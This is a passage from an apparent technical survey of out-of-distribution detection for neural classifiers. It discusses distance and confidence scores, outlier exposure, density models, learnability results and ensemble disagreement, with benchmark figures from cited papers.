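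Hybrid scores, which combine confidence with distance, would help if the two failed on different images. Li and colleagues tested this with ViM and with a simple sum of the normalized MSP and Mahalanobis scores. Both hybrids improved detection of textures for many models, but neither had a consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The logits are computed from the last-layer features, so an OOD image with the same features as an ID image also has the same logits, and combining the two doesn't help tell the images apart.

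Pasarkar and Dieng also found mixed results. Weighting the relative Mahalanobis distance by the classifier's probabilities raised its average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.868 to 0.883, but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None of the four hybrids they compared, including VNS, was best on all five combinations of dataset and network.

### The invisible gorilla effect

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detectors spotted small foreign objects in an image more easily when the objects resembled the region that the classifier relies on. This is an exception to what researchers usually expect, which is that OOD inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed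 to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later studies found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looks like what they are watching.

The main experiments used photographs of skin lesions, which doctors sometimes mark with ink or photograph next to a color chart. The researchers trained networks to classify lesions as malignant or benign using only images without ink or charts, then measured how well detectors flagged images that had them. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close to the reddish brown of lesions, than for black ink. Failing to detect other colors matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink.

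To find out how general the effect is, Anthony and colleagues labeled 11,355 images by the color of the foreign object and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, which also included chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts. Most methods did worse when the object's color differed from that of the relevant region. On the skin images, methods based on hidden features lost an average of 7.1 points, while those based on the network's output or last-layer features lost 1.5.

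The table shows AUROCs for several scores with a ResNet-18 on the skin images. The last row gives the result of a correction discussed below.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Charts similar in color to lesions | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| ViM | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.652 | 0.640 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
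| Mahalanobis after projection | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.958 | 0.977 |

A detector can work poorly even if its performance drops little when the color changes. MSP was nearly as good on one color as on another, but it detected charts only slightly better than chance. The Mahalanobis score detected almost all the charts, but it was worse than MSP on ink that wasn't red.

The effect is much larger for ink than for charts. For the Mahalanobis score, the gap between similar and dissimilar ink was 13 points with ResNet-18, 10 with a transformer and 28 with VGG16, another convolutional network. For charts, it was 1.3 points with ResNet-18 and 0.3 with each of the others. Only 22 images contained red ink alone, while each color group had more than 900 charts. The researchers repeated the experiments with 25 trained networks, so the results don't depend on one training run, but they tested all 25 on the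 same 22 images, which leaves the size of the ink effect uncertain. The benchmarks with metal nuts and pills were even smaller, with 16 and 18 OOD images.

Recoloring the charts while keeping their texture gave better evidence that color itself plays a role. When the researchers turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938. When they gave the other charts the average color of a lesion, it rose from 0.954 to 0.961. These changes are small, but they can't come from other differences between the two groups of photographs.

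The other experiment changed the region that the classifier relies on. The researchers trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts, which look bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, with AUROC falling by an average of 6.3% from the brightest to the darkest. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. With these networks, dark squares were easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest to the brightest. The squares were the same in both cases, so which ones are easier to detect must depend on the training images.

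Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how distance scores weight directions. They found that the features most sensitive to ink color tended to lie along directions in which the training data also varied a lot (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis score divides by the variance, so a large change in color may add little to the score, just as 5 units counted as 1 in the earlier example.

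They tested this by using the images with charts to find the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colors, then removing those directions from the features. On the ink images, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for dissimilar colors and barely changed for red ink. The correction therefore carried over from charts to ink, at least within the same collection of skin images. It also helped several other feature-based methods, but it made one, XOOD-M, worse on every color. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the other colors.

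The success of the projection supports only part of the explanation. Removing directions can never raise a Mahalanobis distance, so the correction must work by lowering the distances of ordinary images more than those of images with ink, not by penalizing unusual colors more. This suggests that the removed directions mostly added noise to the ranking, but it doesn't explain why red ink stood out.

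Changing the training images was less reliable. Randomly changing their colors during training narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

### Are these errors irreducible?

No detector can avoid every error, because two sources can produce the same image. But dogs and cats look different, so this doesn't explain the failure on dogs. The error that Li and colleagues call irreducible is irreducible only for a given set of learned features.

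Even for those features, a more flexible detector could have a lower error than the oracle, which is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If OOD features surrounded a compact group of ID features, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the center would separate them perfectly. The oracle is still a useful benchmark. Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the best possible performance, and none of the six detectors in their comparison of larger models beat it on ImageNet-OOD.

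The oracle also used only the last layer. A network computes its last features from earlier ones, so they can lose information about the input but can't gain any. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at different depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the earlier layers often detected OOD images better than the last one. For the skin images, the choice of layer could even remove the advantage of red ink. Anthony and colleagues reported results for each method's best setting on each type of object, but a user could not identify that setting in advance. They also cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one kind of object was the worst for another. Using another layer can recover lost information, but the developer has to know what to look for, as with the choice of directions.

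Different training can change a network's features. A network that also had to separate cats from dogs would need features that are unnecessary for the three-class network. Larger models with broader pretraining learn more of these distinctions, but the improvement is slow. For the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%.

Improving the score without changing the features also has a limit. Wang and Xiao (2026) proved in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no change to a score's ranking can be an improvement for every choice of ID and OOD data. Suppose the old score ranks input y as more unusual than input x, and the new score reverses that order. If x is the only ID input and y the only OOD input, AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Such one-image distributions are artificial, and a new score could still work better on all the data a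 user is likely to meet. But any claim of improvement depends on some assumption about that data.

Wang and Xiao also tested a method that moves each input's features toward nearby training features and then measures how closely they match a class. With settings selected on ImageNet, the method raised AUROC from 0.718 to 0.729 on separate ImageNet validation data, but lowered it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The best-matching class didn't change for any of the 20,205 inputs they checked. Moving features toward the training data made OOD inputs look more familiar too, and on the three datasets where AUROC fell, this reversed more correct rankings than incorrect ones.

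## Do outlier examples or models of the input density solve the problem?

Training a classifier only on known classes does little to teach it what separates them from everything else. Researchers have tried to supply this information by adding outlier examples to the training data, giving the classifier a class for unknown inputs, pretraining on much broader data, or modeling how common each input is.

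### Training on outliers

In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, the classifier also trains on images that belong to none of its classes. Li and colleagues describe the loss, which can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

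The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by α, is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier the same probability for each of the K known classes. If the cat-dog classifier gives an airplane a 95% probability of being a dog, the second term is 1.52 before weighting. If the classifier gives each class 50%, the term falls to its minimum of 0.69.

A photograph of a cat next to a dog should also get 50% for each class, so even after ideal training, MSP and entropy can't distinguish this familiar but ambiguous picture from the airplane.

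Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from 597 other classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six semantic-shift datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on photographs of the known classes from two other collections and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This loss matters when the classifier should tolerate such changes, although Anthony and colleagues point out that some covariate shifts produce inputs it should reject.

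In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested outlier exposure on three ID datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for near and far OOD data. The last row is for OCL, which assigns outliers to an extra class.

| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
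| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| Extra class (OCL) | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.889 | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.898 |

Training with outlier examples improved OOD detection a lot on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes, it improved detection of near-OOD data only slightly and made detection of far-OOD data worse. Accuracy on ordinary ID images fell by less than one point with outlier exposure on all three datasets, but the loss could be larger under covariate shift.

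The choice of outliers may explain part of the difference. The ImageNet-200 outliers came from ImageNet's other 800 classes, so they had the same style as the ID images, while the CIFAR outliers came from a different collection. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained with outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets. A detector that does this may fail on unknown classes that share the ID images' style.

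Wan and colleagues blame the uniform target, which treats a school bus as equally unlike a truck and a cat. Their method instead uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. This raised the far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 to 0.892, which is still below the result of training without outliers.

### Adding a "none of these" class

An extra class lets a softmax classifier assign probability to "neither". With logits of 1 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the probability of "dog" is 95%. Adding a "neither" class with a logit of 7 lowers "dog" to 5% and gives "neither" 95%. Choosing training examples for this class is difficult because it has to cover everything else.

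Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes and measured how similar each class name was to those used in training. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

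The extra class therefore estimates the right kind of quantity, the probability that an input is an outlier, but only for outliers like those in training. This can work when a developer knows which outliers to expect, such as blank scans or pictures of the wrong body part. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic for problems like autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs differ each time.

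### Broad pretraining and class names

A network pretrained on many kinds of images learns distinctions that its final task doesn't require. This helps with out-of-distribution detection, but in tests by Li and colleagues, practical detectors remained well behind the linear oracle even as models grew.

More recent models do better. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took features from DINOv3 without retraining it and fitted a single Gaussian to the features of ID images, ignoring their labels. With ImageNet-200 as ID data, the Mahalanobis distance gave these AUROCs:

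| DINOv3 model | SSB-Hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| ViT-B (base) | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| ViT-L (large) | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The large model's average, 0.887, is higher than any near-OOD result that Wan and colleagues obtained on ImageNet-200 with a much smaller network, with or without outliers. The choice of detector also mattered less for larger models. On average, a more complex detector scored 0.093 lower than the Mahalanobis distance with the small model, but only 0.005 lower with the large one.

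Scale helped less consistently with text. On CLINC150, a dataset of user requests, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, to 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. On a test with movie reviews as ID data, it fell from 0.965 to 0.951.

Success with these models doesn't show that they can detect content absent from their training data. Some of the best results on ImageNet-OOD came from classifiers pretrained on its source collection, so the test classes were new only to the final task. These classifiers had a much higher AUROC than others with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Large models can also fail on hard cases, such as the mislabeled images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected.

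The same doubt is stronger for vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images with captions. MCM uses such a model to flag pictures that match none of the names of the known classes well. NegLabel also compares the picture with names of things outside those classes. Suppose an airplane picture has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.22 to "dog", and the model divides similarities by 0.01 before softmax. With only these two names, "dog" gets 88% of the probability. If the list also includes "airplane", with a similarity of 0.29, "cat" and "dog" together get about 0.1%. The added names act like an extra class described in words, so NegLabel needs no outlier images, but the list has to contain something close to what the new picture shows.

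The captions seen in pretraining also matter. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, withheld a quarter of the classes in each of three datasets and tested whether detectors could flag images from those classes. In one configuration, CLIPN, a CLIP-based detector, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on car models and 0.85 on foods, against 0.69 and 0.79 for MSP with a classifier trained on the remaining classes. On facial expressions, CLIPN reached only 0.44, against 0.71 for MSP. The researchers found that captions in the pretraining data often named the make and model of a car, while some images associated with "angry" showed no face, such as one of an angry fist.

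Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...*, found the usual tests so easy that they don't distinguish recent methods from one another. On three harder benchmarks, CLIP-based detectors all struggled to some degree, and none was consistently the best.

*OODBench* (2026) argues that modern vision-language models break the assumption that OOD categories are unseen. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore define OOD separately for each model: a concept is OOD if the model's similarity score between a picture of the concept and its name is below a threshold set on background images. They tested 37 models on pictures of 560 concepts, including recent events, fictional things and unusual viewpoints. Every model recognized fewer than 80% of the pictures and fewer than 60% of a harder subset. Models released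 in 2025 averaged 52% on the harder subset, barely more than those from 2024.

These rates probably understate what the models can recognize. Luo and colleagues built the harder subset by selecting pictures that an early CLIP model matched poorly with their assigned names. Some of these pictures may be bad search results that don't show the concept.

### Why a low density does not settle the question

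A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs without needing labels. Some generative models compute a density p(x), which is high where training inputs are concentrated. It seems natural to flag inputs with a low density, but Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, then

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

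The model estimates only p(x|ID). Suppose this density is 0.001 for two inputs, and 1% of all inputs are OOD. If p(x|OOD) is 0.1 for the first input, it has about a 50% chance of being OOD. If p(x|OOD) is 0.00001 for the second, the chance is about 0.01%. Both inputs have the same p(x|ID), so no threshold on it can separate them.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) showed that ranking inputs by density is optimal if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. Then p(x|OOD) is the same everywhere, so only p(x|ID) affects the ranking.

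However, whether a distribution is uniform depends on how the inputs are encoded. If a number x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If a program stores x² instead, the density becomes 5 for x = 0.1 and 0.56 for x = 0.9. The inputs are the same, but the density at one is now nine times the density at the other. The ratio of densities in Bayes' rule doesn't change, because the new encoding multiplies both by the same factor at any given input.

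Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse model makes a better detector. ID inputs follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = e^{2x - 2}$$

The best detector therefore gives higher OOD scores to larger values of x, and its AUROC is 0.92. A perfect model of the ID data gives higher scores to values farther from 0. It gives −3 and 3 the same score, although 3 is about 55 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one, and −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID mean at a very large negative number ranks inputs almost exactly as the best detector does.

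The bad model succeeds only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the accurate model's would still be 0.86. So density can be a reasonable compromise for someone who knows nothing about the OOD inputs, but a more accurate density model won't necessarily be a better detector.

Li and colleagues saw the same problem with images. They trained normalizing flows, networks that compute an exact density, on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Models that fit the faces better did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 better, and AUROC eventually fell as the fit improved.

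A density can also reflect distinctions that don't matter, so the user has to decide which ones do. Li and colleagues imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, a given dog breed is 100 times rarer than a given cat breed. A model of breed frequencies would make every dog look far more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help to detect airplanes.

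### Typical inputs and likelihood ratios

Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs than to in-distribution ones. One explanation is that the points where a distribution is densest need not be typical samples from it.

A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the origin. But the squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1 each, so almost all samples lie at a distance of about √1,000, or 31.6, and the standard deviation of that distance is about 0.7. Practically no samples fall near the origin, even though the density there is about e⁵⁰⁰ times higher than at this distance, because the region around the origin has so little volume.

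In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test. As *LACToS* (2026) explains, it compares the average negative log-likelihood of one or more inputs with the entropy of the ID distribution, the value expected for ID inputs. It flags inputs that are too likely as well as too unlikely. For a single input to the Gaussian above, the difference is (r² − 1,000)/2, where r is the input's distance from the origin. This is close to 0 for most samples and −500 at the origin.

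Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property the test measures. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is √1,000 from the origin, which is a typical distance. But the average of its coordinates is 1, while for real samples this average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A test based on the average would flag this point and accept the origin, while a test based on distance would do the opposite.

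In another reply, Ren and colleagues (2019) divided the likelihood by that of a second, "background" model. This resembles the ratio in Bayes' rule, with the background model in place of the unknown OOD distribution. The method's performance depends on how well the background model substitutes for that distribution.

The table gives AUROCs that Barkley and colleagues compiled for these methods, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The likelihoods in the first row come from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images.

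| Method | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| Mahalanobis, DINOv3 ViT-L features | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.970 |

An AUROC of 0.091 means that likelihood ranked a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 image in about 91% of pairs. The typicality test largely corrected this, but none of the first three methods did much better than chance on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The DINOv3 features worked on all three datasets, but the comparison is unequal because DINOv3 was trained on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

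### What diffusion models add

A detector can add noise to an image, remove it with a diffusion model, and use the reconstruction error as its score. This assumes that a model trained on ID images reconstructs them better than other images. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed textures it had never seen. Its diffusion loss failed completely at detecting these textures, although it worked fairly well on photographs of species from iNaturalist.

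Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, proved that this can happen even with an ideal denoiser for the ID data. At a given noise level, the difference between the average errors is

$$E_{\text{OOD}} - E_{\text{ID}} = (D_{\text{OOD}} - D_{\text{ID}}) + M$$

Here D is the error that remains when each source has its own ideal denoiser, and M is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images. M can't be negative, but D may be much lower for OOD images if they are simpler. Suppose D is 10 for ordinary photographs and 3 for plain textures, and M is 4 for the textures. The textures then have an average error of 7, compared with 10 for the photographs, so the detector scores them as more familiar.

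Javid and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly an intermediate layer responds to small changes in the input. Across 12 dataset pairs, this raised the average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest earlier method. The method needs no OOD data, but it uses rotated and flipped ID images as substitutes to choose the layer. It therefore assumes that a layer sensitive to those changes will also respond to real OOD inputs.

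Density can work well when it tracks the relevant kind of novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) reports that log-likelihoods from a diffusion model closely matched independent measures of how new a complex was. Across eight datasets, the median log-likelihood also correlated strongly with the performance of a separate prediction model trained on the same data. This supports using log-likelihood as a warning in that field, though the correlation is between whole datasets, not individual predictions.

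### When can OOD detection be learned?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied which assumptions make detection possible in principle. Their learner is given only ID examples and a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, without being told which pair is the true one. Detection is learnable if, for every pair in the set, enough examples bring the learner's error as close as desired to the lowest possible error, with high probability. Learning is uniform if one sample size is enough for all pairs, and non-uniform if the required size can depend on the pair.

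If the ID and OOD distributions overlap, some inputs could have come from either, so no detector can be perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri credit Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath with discussing this obstacle in 2021. Even if the distributions don't overlap, ID examples may not be enough to find a good detector. For example, if ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the only OOD input is one unknown number in that range, no finite set of ID examples shows which number it is. A detector that accepts everything misses it, and one that rejects a random half of the range catches it only half the time and also rejects half of the ID inputs.

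Garov and Chaudhuri used a similar construction to disprove a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is uniformly learnable whenever a sufficiently simple set of rules contains a perfect one. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that if the learner knows only that the distributions don't overlap, and 10% of inputs are OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below 9%, compared with 10% from accepting every input.

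The table summarizes what further assumptions achieve. In every row, the ID and OOD distributions occupy separate regions.

| Further assumption | Learnable? | Uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The regions are at least a known distance apart | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| The ID or OOD density changes smoothly, to a known degree | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
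| The ID region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The ID region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When the regions are at least a distance τ apart, the learner can accept every input within τ of a training example. This never accepts an OOD input, and with enough examples it rejects few ID ones, but the number needed can be enormous. A ball of radius τ in 10 dimensions has a volume of about 2.55τ¹⁰, so covering a cube with sides of 10τ takes at least 3.9 billion examples. Real features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, although the data may occupy only a small part of that space. The regions must also be a known distance apart in the features that the detector uses. They were not in the three-class network from the previous section, where dogs and cats had nearly the same features.

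These results concern guarantees that hold for every permitted pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties. But a user can't easily tell whether the next source of inputs shares those properties.

### Detectors trained without labels

Yang, Yu and Desell proved a more specific result, the "label blindness" theorem, about detectors that learn features without class labels. It applies when an input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training task depends only on $x_1$ while the labels that define familiar and unfamiliar classes depend only on $x_2$. For example, $x_1$ might be a person's identity and $x_2$ their facial expression.

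The proof combines two results. First, a network that keeps only what its task requires discards all information about $x_2$. Second, selecting training images by expression doesn't change the distribution of identities, so the choice of ID classes can't restore the lost information. The features therefore contain no information about expressions, and any detector that uses them performs no better than chance.

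The guarantee depends on the two parts being fully independent and on the network discarding everything it doesn't need. Real data and networks rarely meet either condition exactly. For partly dependent parts, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which limits accuracy by how much information the features contain about the label. If inputs from known and new classes are equally common and the features contain 0.1 bits of information about whether an input is known or new, at least 32% of decisions must be wrong, compared with 50% if the features contain no such information.

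They tested the prediction on the same three datasets as CLIPN, whose known and withheld classes share many visual features. SimCLR learns to match two altered versions of the same image, and the rotation method learns to recognize how an image has been turned. The diffusion method fills in masked parts of the image and measures how much the result differs from the original. The table gives AUROCs.

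| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbors | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

Apart from SimCLR on foods, the methods without labels were close to chance. SimCLR did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look more different, and performed strongly on far OOD data. A method can therefore do well on ordinary benchmarks and still fail in this way.

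The DINOv3 detector also used no labels, but its results don't contradict the theorem, which rules out only a method that works for every possible set of labels. The detector's features separated many new object classes, so they must have contained information about those classes. Training with labels doesn't remove the limit either, because a classifier can discard information that its own classes don't require. A user who needs to detect new expressions, car models or diseases has to test whether the features distinguish them, which can't be done with examples from a different collection.

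## Does disagreement between models reveal what they do not know?

A single classifier's prediction can be uncertain because the picture is ambiguous or because the training data contained too little information about how to classify it. Several methods are designed to distinguish these two cases by producing many predictions for the same input. The idea is that if different networks fit the training data equally well but disagree about a new picture, the data did not determine the answer.

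### Where the predictions come from

A Bayesian neural network treats its parameters θ as unknown. It starts from a prior distribution over possible parameter values, and Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution given the training data D:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta) \, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The posterior favors parameter values that make the training labels likely. To classify an input, the method draws N sets of parameters from the posterior, runs the network with each set, and averages the resulting probabilities. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so practical methods approximate it:

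- **Monte Carlo dropout** uses one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training, and developers normally disable it afterward. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input many times, so each run uses a different random part of the network.
- **Deep ensembles** consist of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data. Each starts from different random parameters and sees the examples in a different order.
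- **Last-layer Laplace approximations** also use one trained network, but treat only its final layer as uncertain. They fit a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained parameters, which is narrow in directions where small changes quickly make the training loss worse. Each draw from this distribution gives a slightly different final layer.

Ensembles take the most compute to train, because every member needs its own training run. According to *Lost in the Folds* (2026), they often outperform Monte Carlo dropout, including on out-of-distribution data. The paper also notes that several medical imaging studies treat networks from cross-validation as if they were deep ensembles, even though those networks train on different portions of the data.

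### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the probabilities from the N predictions, and let H be entropy. The usual decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The formula estimates the aleatoric part as the average entropy of the ensemble members' individual predictions. The epistemic part, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of ensemble member. It measures how much knowing which member made a prediction would help someone guess the predicted class.

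The table applies the formula to an ensemble of cat-dog classifiers.

| Picture | Probability of "dog" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat next to a dog | 50% from every member | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Fox | 100% from half the members, 0% from the rest | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Airplane | 99% from every member | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% for both the cat-and-dog picture and the fox, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them, but the disagreement between models does. This matters because the two pictures call for different responses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, which a person may be able to identify. If something hides the object, asking a person doesn't help, and it is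 better to take another picture.

The airplane example shows the method's blind spot. Every member makes the same wrong prediction, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. This can easily happen because the members learned from the same images and labels, so they may all rely on the same features. As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, the calculation never explicitly compares an input with the training inputs. It detects unfamiliar inputs only if the members respond to them differently, which developers have to test.

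Ensembles can still help where a single network fails. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence usually approaches 100% as an input is scaled up without limit. This applies to each ensemble member separately, but the members may become confident in different classes. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty then falls to zero while its epistemic uncertainty stays high, as in the fox example. If all the members choose the same class, both fall to zero.

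### What happens as the training data grow?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty measures something other than whether an input is OOD. With unlimited ID data, the posterior narrows to a single set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even for OOD inputs. But airplanes would still be unfamiliar to a model trained only on cats and dogs, however many photographs it was trained on.

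One experiment used a last-layer Laplace approximation. The final layer learned to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network with one fixed set of parameters.

For example, suppose that, given an airplane, the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by 3, so one fixed network gives "dog" a probability of 95%. With little training data, the difference might vary between draws with a standard deviation of 4, and the average probability of "dog" would be about 75%. With 100 times as much data, the standard deviation would typically fall to about 0.4, and the average would return to 95%.

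The argument is strongest for methods like this one, because enough varied examples determine the parameters of a final layer on fixed features, but they may not determine how a whole network treats every possible input. Two networks could agree on every cat and dog but still disagree about airplanes, no matter how many cats and dogs they were trained on. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) say in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that ideally, with more data, the plausible models should come to agree on ID inputs while still disagreeing on OOD ones. Ordinary training rewards only the agreement on ID inputs, so the disagreement on OOD inputs has to arise by chance.

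### Why larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks often disagree less than smaller ones, even though more parameters should allow more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, varying the network size and the amount of training data. On handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to peak.

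This "hole" affected OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, AUROC was worse than chance for large networks trained on little data. It was also worse than chance for small networks trained on a lot of data, which the researchers could not explain. Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data, so more ID data does not always make disagreement useless.

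Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed an explanation based on averaging. Suppose four networks classify a fox, and two are certain it is a cat and two that it is a dog. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.693. If we average the predictions of each "cat" network with those of a "dog" network, both pairs give 50% for each class, so the epistemic uncertainty between the pairs is zero. The total is still 0.693, but the formula now counts all of it as aleatoric.

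Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. As the groups got larger, disagreement between them shrank and detection of house numbers became slightly worse. Averages of larger groups vary less, so disagreement between the groups must eventually vanish as they grow, which Kirsch also showed mathematically.

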